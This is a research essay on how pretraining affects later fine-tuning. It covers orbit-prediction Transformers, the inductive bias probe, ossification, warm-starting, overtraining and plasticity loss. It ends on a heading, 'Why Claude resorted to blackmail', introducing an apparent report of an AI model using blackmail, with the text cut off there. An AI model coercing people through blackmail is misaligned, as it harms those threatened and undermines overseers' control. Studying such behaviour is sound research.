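Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalised correlations between the reward and several measured features, including length and flattery. This nearly eliminated the reward's correlation with length, tone and flattery on a benchmark of subtle comparisons. The model's average accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best of 12 other reward models. On the hardest comparisons its accuracy was only 46.9%, and five of the other models did better. Removing known shortcuts evidently doesn't ensure that a reward model learns what makes a response good.

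Neither study varied the pretrained model while holding everything else fixed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings, then had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

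The Llama reward model ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma reward model did, and words about love and relationships lower. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original models, even before they had been trained as assistants. During training on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third and then stayed roughly constant.

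More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma in these experiments, but largely removing it took about 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The three families differ in design as well as in pretraining text, so the gap may not come from the text alone. In another team's reward models, a clear gap between Llama and Gemma remained after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because the team deliberately preserved the original model's ability to generate text during training.

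## A model that predicts orbits but does not learn gravity

Language models can rely on surface cues even when they can learn the grammatical rule. A network that predicts physical motion may likewise rely on patterns in the paths without learning the law behind them. Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network pretrained only to predict planets' positions would learn anything like Newton's law.

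They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded 1,000 positions from each at intervals of a week or six months. They rounded every coordinate to one of 7,000 bins and trained a Transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

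The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet. According to Newton, the force between two bodies with masses *m₁* and *m₂* at a distance *r* is

*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

where *G* is a constant. For the eight planets of our own solar system, they labelled 1% of the positions with the true force. The network's predictions for the remaining positions were poor, though Vafa and colleagues show this in drawings and give no error figure. A simple method that copied forces from the two most similar labelled states did well, but it had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

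Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using about 10,000 systems. They then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions.

| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
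| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. The same search found the true law in all five samples when it was given the simple method's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, so the formulas may differ partly because the search is unstable when no short formula fits well.

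The orbit experiments did not include a network that started from random weights and was trained on forces. They therefore show misdirected learning, but not whether pretraining made the forces slower or harder to learn.

### The inductive bias probe

One failed task does not show how a network generalises on others. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed the inductive bias probe, which tests whether a network generalises according to a structure that the researcher has proposed. The structure assigns a state to every input. The researcher creates many small datasets with random labels, giving inputs in the same state the same label, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each. She then compares the copies' predictions on other inputs. For labels of 0 or 1, the two scores are

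*R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)*

*D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)*

averaged over the datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them.

One of their test problems is a lattice, a row of positions along which something moves. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" with each move. The network receives only the calls, and the state is the pad where the frog ends up. Suppose the frog starts on pad 1 and we have four inputs:

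- A: right (pad 2)
- B: right, stay (pad 2)
- C: right, right (pad 3)
- D: right, right, stay (pad 3)

Here are invented predictions after fine-tuning on four datasets, from an ideal network and from one that mistakes D for pad 2.

| Labels of pads 2 and 3 | Ideal network: A, B, C, D | Flawed network: A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
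| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Two pairs share a state (A with B, and C with D), which makes eight comparisons across the four datasets. The flawed network's predictions agree in six of them, so its R-IB is 0.75. The other four pairs make 16 comparisons, and its predictions differ in four, so its D-IB is 0.25. The ideal network has an R-IB of 1. Its D-IB is 0.5 because two random labels are the same half the time.

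Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. On this scale, the flawed network would score 0.5 on each. Either score means little without the other, because a network that always gives the same answer has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, while one that guesses at random has an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1.

For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, all of which are continuous. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 datasets whose labels were linear functions of the state. They then measured the distances between its predictions and compared them with the same distances for a learner that knew the state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

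### Lily pads and Othello boards

The lattice and Othello experiments do include networks with random starting weights. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc. The networks learned from lists of moves and never saw the state, which in Othello is the position of the discs on the board. After pretraining, their top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time.

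Vafa and colleagues tested a Transformer, two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer ones (Mamba and Mamba-2). The four recurrent networks read a sequence while updating a running summary of it. For the Othello probe, they used reorderings of the same opening moves, so that a network couldn't recognise a board from the set of moves alone. Each cell gives the score from a random start, then the score after pretraining.

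| Network | Five pads: R-IB | Five pads: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

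On the five-pad lattice, pretraining improved every score except the Transformer's D-IB. The pretrained networks did well with two or three pads and worse as the number grew, and the Transformer consistently scored lowest. In Othello, pretraining usually made predictions for the same board more consistent, but it made every network worse at distinguishing boards. Some of that decline is harmless, since the randomly initialized RNN scored close to random guessing. The Transformer's decline is harder to dismiss, because its D-IB fell by 0.22 with no gain in R-IB.

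### Boards with the same legal moves

Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves. A network that only has to predict legal moves can treat such boards alike, so Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The pretrained Transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones. In the lattice, the three middle pads also allow the same moves. The gap was statistically significant for all five designs in both Othello and the lattice.

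When pretrained networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board made mistakes, many of their incorrect boards still allowed the same moves as the true one. The networks seem to group boards by their legal next moves. But boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain why a network might learn some squares less well. If a square affects which moves are legal next, errors in predicting the next move directly train the network to represent it. The network learns to represent other squares only indirectly, either from predicting later moves or because the same weights process every point in the game. On their scale, the 95% interval for direct influence was 2.85 to 12.38 for squares that affected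 the next move and −4.69 to 2.74 for the others. Total influence was also lower for the others, but still positive.

A network that groups boards this way may still have learned something about the game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that a network trained on moves alone can acquire an internal model of the board and rules. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves in an Othello network's activations and distinguish three kinds of rule violation. But the network may not use this information when it learns a new task.

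### Do the scores predict later learning?

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks to predict three properties of the board: which colour had more discs, whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black had more along the edges. Pretraining improved accuracy for every design on every task. On the first task, the Transformer's accuracy was 75.4% from a random start and 95.6% after pretraining. The Transformer's lower D-IB therefore did not lead to negative transfer on these tasks.

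The researchers combined the probe's scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) to compare them with these results. The ratio's correlations with accuracy across the ten networks, recalculated from the published scores, are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 on the three tasks, so networks with higher ratios tended to be less accurate. The researchers reported these correlations without the minus signs and concluded that networks with better scores transfer better.

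The randomly initialized RNN strongly affects this result. Its near-random predictions give it a D-IB of 0.99, so its ratio has a denominator of 0.01 and comes to about 23, while no other network exceeds 5. It also had the lowest accuracy on the edge task. Among the five pretrained networks, the correlations are still negative, at about −0.6 to −0.7, but five networks are too few to be conclusive. The published results don't support using this ratio to predict how well a network will fine-tune.

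### Can orbits reveal force?

Force may be an unfair fine-tuning task. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so a network given only positions can't work out the mass, yet the force is proportional to it. Vafa and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Distance was then the only quantity in Newton's formula that varied within a system. They also pretrained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. The results hardly changed, and the formula fitted to this network's predictions was *m₁* / *eʳ*. Missing masses also can't easily explain the poor force directions, since the force on a planet points towards its star whatever their masses.

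A second objection is that different laws can produce the same orbit. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity, which weakens with distance, with a spring-like force that grows with distance. If both pull equally hard at a distance of 1, they can produce exactly the same circular orbit there, and even a perfect recording of that orbit could not be used to tell them apart. Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 would distinguish them, because its initial acceleration would be a quarter of the value at distance 1 under gravity and twice that value under the spring-like force. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) adds that the two laws remain approximately equivalent on nearly circular orbits.

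This objection is weaker for a large collection of orbits. The simulated planets were at many distances from their stars, and some of their orbits were far from circular. Under gravity, a planet four times as far from a star as another planet takes eight times as long to orbit it, whereas under the spring force the two would take the same time. The data therefore rule out the spring force, but a network could still predict the orbits without calculating gravity, because Kepler's ellipses give the same positions.

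### Networks that do represent force

Changing the design of the network can make it represent force. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the original failure to the 7,000 bins. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated representations, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe for position explained only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points.

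Liu and colleagues trained new Transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many earlier positions the network could see. Over a short time step,

*next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²*

A network given only two positions therefore needs the acceleration, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The table gives the share of variation that linear probes could explain.

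| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network given more positions also made better long-range predictions, so prediction accuracy alone would favour Kepler's approach. The experiment was easier than the original because gravity had the same strength in every system. If the star's mass varied, two positions would not be enough to determine the acceleration. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not fine-tune the networks to predict force, so we don't know whether representing force would have helped the networks learn to predict it.

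Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) did fine-tune on force in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, using 25 labels per orbit in a set-up closer to the original. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions of the force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The average was 0.337 after ordinary pretraining. It rose to 0.544 when the network used positions relative to the star and also learned to predict how its representation of each planet would change. These averages correspond to angles of about 70 and 57 degrees, so even the better network was far from Newton's law. That network came from a single pretraining run. Another network predicted positions more accurately but did worse on the direction of force.

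Model size could also matter. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that the model, with 109 million weights, is about four orders of magnitude smaller than the largest language models. Vafa and colleagues did test three large models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) by giving them orbits with 10 of 450 force values filled in, and most of the predictions were poor. But the researchers didn't tell these models that the values were forces, and could neither pretrain them on orbits nor fine-tune them. Liu and colleagues' success with small networks shows that a network doesn't have to be large to represent force, but not what a much larger one would learn from the original data.

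### Prediction and understanding

Researchers disagree about whether learning ellipses instead of forces counts as a failure. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu points out that people can predict the path of a flying ball without knowing Newton's equations. On this view, Kepler's geometry is a valid model of the world, and several models may work equally well when the only task is to predict orbits. But Liu's evidence that networks learn ellipses comes from the redesigned networks, so the original network may have learned something less orderly.

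Vafa replied, according to MIT, that Kepler's and Newton's models worked about equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to new ones. By that standard, a network that predicts orbits has not learned enough to predict forces. Liu suggests pretraining on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where continuing an ellipse would give wrong predictions. Training to reduce those errors would favor learning forces, which training on orbits alone does not do.

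## Pretrained weights that are harder to retrain

The orbit experiments lacked a comparison with a random start. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison with language models learning Python. Some of the Transformers trained only on Python, while others pretrained on ordinary text from web pages, books and Wikipedia before fine-tuning on Python. All trained until their error on new Python code stopped falling, so the results concern final performance rather than learning speed.

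### What pretraining is worth in data

Effective data transferred is the extra Python that a randomly started model of the same size would need to match the fine-tuned one. If a pretrained model fine-tuned on 1 million characters does as well as a randomly started model trained on 50 million, pretraining was worth 49 million characters. When Python was scarce, Hernandez and colleagues found that this amount followed a simple formula:

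*D = k × F^α × N^β*

*D* is the effective data transferred, *F* is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For models pretrained on text, *k* was 19,000, *α* was 0.18 and *β* was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, *F*^0.18 is about 9.7 and *N*^0.38 is about 774, so *D* is about 142 million characters, or 475 times the Python the model saw. The researchers' measured curves for the same case gave a multiple of about 1,000, so the formula is only a rough guide here.

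Because *α* is small, the benefit grows much more slowly than the fine-tuning data. With 100 times as much Python, the formula gives 326 million characters, only 11 times the 30 million used for fine-tuning. Making the model ten times larger would raise *D* by about as much as collecting 100 times as much Python.

Some models were pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, and for them *k* was 210,000 and *α* was 0.096. In the example above, pretraining on the mix would be worth about 546 million characters, but its value would grow even more slowly as Python data was added.

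The formula always gives a positive number, so it can't describe harm from pretraining. It fitted well only when a model had less than a tenth of the Python it would need to get within about 1% of the error it would reach with unlimited Python.

### Small models that never caught up

As the amount of Python training data approached that limit, pretraining began to hurt small models. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million weights did better when trained from scratch. Even with 10 or 100 times the limit, small pretrained models never matched those trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this effect ossification.

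On a small dataset, fine-tuning took a fifth to half as many passes through the data as training from scratch, but on a large dataset it took about as many.

Ossification doesn't fit the linear theory of Tahir and colleagues, in which full fine-tuning on plentiful data eventually does as well as training from a random start. Something about training real networks must keep pretrained ones from reaching the better solution. The cause could simply be the training settings, since Hernandez and colleagues used ones tuned for training on text from scratch. They thought better tuning might remove the pretrained models' disadvantage, and that large models might behave differently.

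A similar reversal appeared in chemistry. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning*, pretrained a network to fill in the hidden types of some atoms in a molecule. They then fine-tuned it to predict properties of molecules, using nine amounts of data from each of three datasets, and compared it with a network trained from scratch. The pretrained network did better with the least data but gained less from each increase. On PCBA, the largest of the three, it fell behind the network trained from scratch at about 40,000 molecules.

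In each dataset, the results for both networks lay close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and the pretrained network's line was less steep. Two lines with different slopes must cross, so the other datasets might show the same reversal if they were large enough. Chen and colleagues suggested ossification as the cause but did not test whether the pretrained weights had become less adaptable.

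### More photographs of the same kind

Some of the harm could have come from unsuitable features, because Python differs from English, and predicting a molecule's properties differs from restoring its atoms. A warm start, which means continuing from weights trained on a smaller dataset after adding more data of the same kind, largely removes this possibility. A company might do this when new data arrives every day.

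In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) randomly split a set of labelled photographs in half. They trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, then on both halves together. For comparison, they trained an identical network on both halves from a random start. The table shows accuracy on new photographs for two optimisation methods, plain gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

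| Pictures | Gradient descent: random start | Gradient descent: warm start | Adam: random start | Adam: warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 56.2% | 51.7% | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 18.2% | 15.5% | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers | 89.4% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The accuracies are low because the researchers left out some standard techniques, such as altering the training pictures at random. In their main illustration, the warm-started and randomly started networks both classified the training pictures perfectly, so the harm from warm-starting was visible only on new pictures. Even a few passes through the first half of the training pictures lowered the final accuracy. When pictures arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap between the two kinds of network widened as the dataset grew.

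A warm start lowered performance by at most 0.9 points in logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers. Its training error has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, so the starting point matters little.

Ash and Adams also tried every combination of four batch sizes (the number of examples per training step) and three learning rates (which set how far each step moves the weights). Some warm-started networks matched the randomly started ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with the weights from the first round, so they had in effect started again.

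### Shrinking the weights

The harm may come from an imbalance between old and new photographs. After the first round, the network already gives the right answer a high score, *s*, on the old ones, so the factor behind gradient starvation, 1 / (1 + eˢ), is close to zero for them and much larger for the new ones.

Ash and Adams proposed a remedy that they named shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, it changes every weight to

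*λ × old weight + a little random noise*

where *λ* is between 0 and 1. In a simple ReLU network with *L* layers, shrinking the weights multiplies every output score by *λ* to the power *L*. The order of the scores stays the same, so the network gives the same answers with less confidence.

In a network with three layers and *λ* = 0.6, the scores shrink to 0.216 of their former size, so a score of 10 becomes 2.16. The network's confidence falls from 99.995% to about 90%, and the factor above rises from 0.00005 to 0.10. The old photographs contribute to the weight changes again, and the network keeps most of what it learned from them.

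When photographs arrived 1,000 at a time, *λ* = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as training from scratch each time, with much less training. Neither shrinking only the last layer nor using standard penalties on large weights solved the problem.

Shrink and perturb also worked when the two datasets were different. Ash and Adams trained networks on one set of images and then on varying amounts of another. Pretraining often helped when the second set was small, but a random start was better once the second set was large enough, and it was hard to predict how large that was. For some dissimilar pairs, the random start was better at every size. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of pretraining and a random start.

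### Raising the learning rate again

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, proposed another way to close the gap. They argued that what matters is the size of each training step relative to the size of the weights. For Adam, this effective learning rate is

*learning rate / overall size of the weights*

For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the square of the weights' overall size. This formula is exact only if multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, but it is a useful approximation for many other networks.

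Weights usually grow during training, and engineers often lower the learning rate as it proceeds. If the weights triple in size and the learning rate falls to a tenth, the effective learning rate under Adam falls to one-thirtieth of its original value. According to Lyle and colleagues, steps that are small relative to the weights push the network towards the lazy regime, while larger steps let it replace its old features.

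Their remedy rescales each layer's weights to their original size after every step, and raises the learning rate when new data arrives before gradually lowering it. The researchers first trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 passes, then on the whole dataset for another 70. With the remedy, all three groups reached the same final accuracy. When the learning rate was raised but the weights could grow freely, the networks changed their features less and did worse.

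This suggests that early training doesn't have to do permanent damage. But every network had a full 70 passes in the second round, so the test doesn't show whether the first round saved any time, which is the usual reason for a warm start. The higher learning rate might have erased what the network had learned, as in Ash and Adams's successful cases. A higher rate can also make training unstable, as it did in some video games that Lyle and colleagues tried. They got better results in those games by raising and lowering the rate repeatedly at first, then keeping it low.

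### When more pretraining makes a worse assistant

Developers often pretrain small language models for much longer than would make the best use of the training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra pretraining still helps after fine-tuning. They used checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. It was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments).

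The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Each score is the average of three fine-tuning runs, using the best learning rate for that checkpoint.

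They called this catastrophic overtraining. In OLMo-1B, it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. When they fine-tuned the model to answer questions about pictures, more pretraining kept improving those answers but could make the model worse at other tasks, such as questions about everyday physical situations. They found no catastrophic overtraining in models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

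The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single training run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero every time. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had pretrained, the more the noise damaged its ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had pretrained longer.

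Overtraining begins when this growing sensitivity outweighs the improvement in the base model. The researchers illustrated it with a two-layer linear network that learns one feature at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength *σ* reduces the error by *σ*². But the network now has a weight of √*σ* for that feature in each layer, and this weight multiplies any noise in the other layer. With *d* inputs, *d* outputs and noise of standard deviation *γ*, the total change in the error after adding noise is

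*2dγ²σ − σ²*

For *d* = 100 and *γ* = 0.05, this is 0.5*σ* − *σ*². Learning a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the error by 0.24, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. The network learns weaker features later, so beyond some point further pretraining improves the original network but makes the noisy one worse.

This differs from ossification. An ossified network adapts too little to new data, whereas an overtrained one is fragile, so a given change to its weights damages more of what it had learned. Springer and colleagues compared longer pretraining with shorter pretraining rather than with a random start, so their results show that pretraining can go on for too long, but not that it was worse than none.

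### How the learning rate affects overtraining

A smaller learning rate changes the weights less and so protects earlier abilities, but it may prevent the model from learning the new task well. Springer and colleagues described what happens as pretraining gets longer if an engineer always picks the learning rate that is best for the new task. If that rate stays constant, performance on both the new task and the old abilities eventually declines. If it falls slowly, performance on the new task may keep improving while the old abilities decline. If it falls quickly enough, neither declines.

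They checked this by fine-tuning models with 30 million weights on six datasets, including math problems, computer code and film reviews. Even with the best learning rate for the new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened performance on that task for two of the datasets and prediction of web text for four. A lower learning rate could delay the damage, but it made performance on the new task somewhat worse.

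The linear theory gives a similar trade-off for a penalty that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. A stronger penalty delays overtraining but leaves a larger error on the new task.

### Eight languages and then Vietnamese

A fine-tuned model may do badly because it forgets old abilities or because it fails to acquire new ones, and the experiments with OLMo-1B did not separate these two effects. The second is loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn new things as training goes on. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured it in GPT-like models with 5 to 314 million weights.

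The researchers trained the models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time.

They plotted the copy's error on new Vietnamese text during this training and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means that the copy learned more slowly, ended with a higher error, or both. They compared each area with the one after the first cycle:

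*change = 100 × (area now / area after the first cycle − 1)*

At first, larger models usually got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because some of what they had learned from other languages was useful. The area fell by more than 1.5% for the 314-million-weight model. But it eventually began to rise for every size, right after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for the 83-million-weight model.

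To find the turning points more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also tested the models within cycles. How well a model learned Vietnamese depended partly on which language it had just seen, with English helping most and Japanese least. They therefore used only tests after Chinese, German and Russian, which helped about equally, and smoothed the results. The turning points roughly followed

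*T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269*

where *P* is the number of weights, excluding those for the vocabulary, and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. The table gives the formula's predictions. The last two rows go beyond the sizes the researchers trained.

| Weights | Predicted start of the decline | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 23 billion tokens | 4,500 |
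| 83 million | 230 billion | 2,800 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

The exponent is below 1, so doubling the number of weights delays the decline by only about 77%. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore expect scale to postpone loss of plasticity but not prevent it. A larger model can train on more text before the decline begins, but on less text per weight. Springer and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the formula predicts that its decline would begin at about 10 trillion. Nobody has tested whether the formula holds at that size, and even in the measured range, some models were some distance from the curve.

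The predictions for 1 and 7 billion weights fit the overtraining results. OLMo-1B got worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the 7-billion-weight models had not got worse by 3 trillion. But the two teams measured different things, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

Models with 5, 12 and 27 million weights also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages together, so the loss does not require abrupt switches between languages. This matters because ordinary pretraining mixes its data. The largest of these models declined more slowly on the mixture, where its area rose above the starting value after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn.

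The researchers found no single cause of the decline when they looked inside the networks. The average size of the weights generally grew, but in the model with 106 million weights it shrank for 12 cycles while learning got worse. In one layer of the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units became nearly inactive, yet the 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity without a similar rise in inactive units. Some attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that select which earlier words to use, came to focus on very few words or spread their attention almost evenly. These changes didn't consistently match the decline either.

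All the changes are relative to the same model after its first cycle. A model that has begun to lose plasticity may still learn Vietnamese much faster than one with random weights. The results therefore show that the benefit of pretraining can shrink, but they don't establish negative transfer.

### Mixing in the target data early

One remedy for pretrained weights that are hard to retrain is to include the target data in pretraining. Specialized pretraining, a method from 2026, mixes many repetitions of a small target dataset into the general text from the start, then fine-tunes on that dataset as usual. The experiments used a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on 200 billion tokens. The target datasets covered written music, mathematical proofs and chemistry, with about 300 million tokens each. When target data made up 5% of the mixture, pretraining went through each dataset about 33 times.

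The table compares the best results with those of ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The last column shows how much of the gap between ordinary models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights the method closed.

| Target data | Reduction in final error | Reduction in pretraining tokens needed | Share of the gap to the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
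| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

On music, the method needed about 114 billion tokens of pretraining to match ordinary pretraining with 200 billion. On proofs, the 1-billion-weight model did better than the ordinary 3-billion-weight model. The method also improved accuracy on related multiple-choice tests, by up to 6 points in mathematics and 4 in music theory. It costs more than fine-tuning an existing model because it requires pretraining a new one, but a smaller model is then cheaper to run.

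The developers attribute these gains mainly to less overfitting, rather than to ordinary pretraining making the weights rigid. A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. During fine-tuning, the model saw only the small target dataset, and its error on new examples began to rise after about five passes. In pretraining, the general text limits this memorisation. A model that has already learned much of the target material also needs less fine-tuning.

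When the developers compared models at the same training error during fine-tuning, those that had seen the music data in pretraining made fewer errors on new music, even after 33 repetitions. The benefit was greatest for the largest model, which fits the overfitting explanation because large models can memorise a small dataset more easily. Ossification, in contrast, appeared in small models with plentiful target data. So the success of early mixing with scarce data is not good evidence that pretrained weights are rigid.

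Early mixing can cause overfitting too. With only 3 or 30 million tokens of music, the benefit of early mixing shrank or disappeared as pretraining got longer. Adding the 30-million-token dataset only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than including it from the start, but 3 million tokens were too few even for late mixing to work. The best proportion of music fell from 10% in short runs to 2% in the longest.

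### What early mixing protects

A model that has learned a skill may lose it when someone fine-tunes it again. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether including some of the skill's data in pretraining helps the skill survive. They pretrained a model with 135 million weights on web text, with or without some music data, then fine-tuned it on music until it stopped improving. They then fine-tuned it on chemistry and tested it on music again.

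Before the chemistry training, the models did about equally well on music, however much of it they had seen in pretraining. Afterwards, those that had seen more had forgotten less, a benefit that a test immediately after the music training would not have shown. The results were similar when the researchers taught instruction following instead of music, and in models with 1 billion weights.

In another test, Feng and colleagues gave every model the same total amount of music and varied only how they split it between pretraining and fine-tuning. Saving all of it for fine-tuning gave the best music results immediately afterwards, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better music results after the chemistry training. The early examples seem to make the skill last, while the later ones improve it in the short term.

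The proposed explanation is missing features, not rigid weights or overfitting. In a two-layer linear network like the one in the cow example, a weight of exactly zero never grows. If general pretraining leaves the weights of features specific to music at zero, fine-tuning on music has to alter features that other tasks also use. Later training on chemistry changes those shared features again, so the model loses some of its musical skill.

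If pretraining includes a little music, the network can learn separate musical features. Chemistry examples don't activate these features, so training on chemistry doesn't change them. A network that lacks a musical feature could probably still learn it during fine-tuning, because real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, but this might take much longer.

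## Assistants that fall back on what pretraining taught them

Mixing target data into pretraining can help a model keep a skill such as writing music. Developers also want an assistant to follow principles, such as never threatening people, in situations that its fine-tuning did not cover. In those situations, the model may fall back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it learned to predict from its pretraining text.

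A network with random weights can't serve as the baseline here because it must learn language before it can follow a principle or break one. Researchers instead give copies of a model different pretraining or midtraining (training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning), then fine-tune all the copies in the same way and compare what they do. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) did this with two copies of one base model, which ended up with different values after identical fine-tuning. Such a comparison can show that earlier text affects an assistant's values, but not whether pretraining as a whole makes values harder to teach.

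### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

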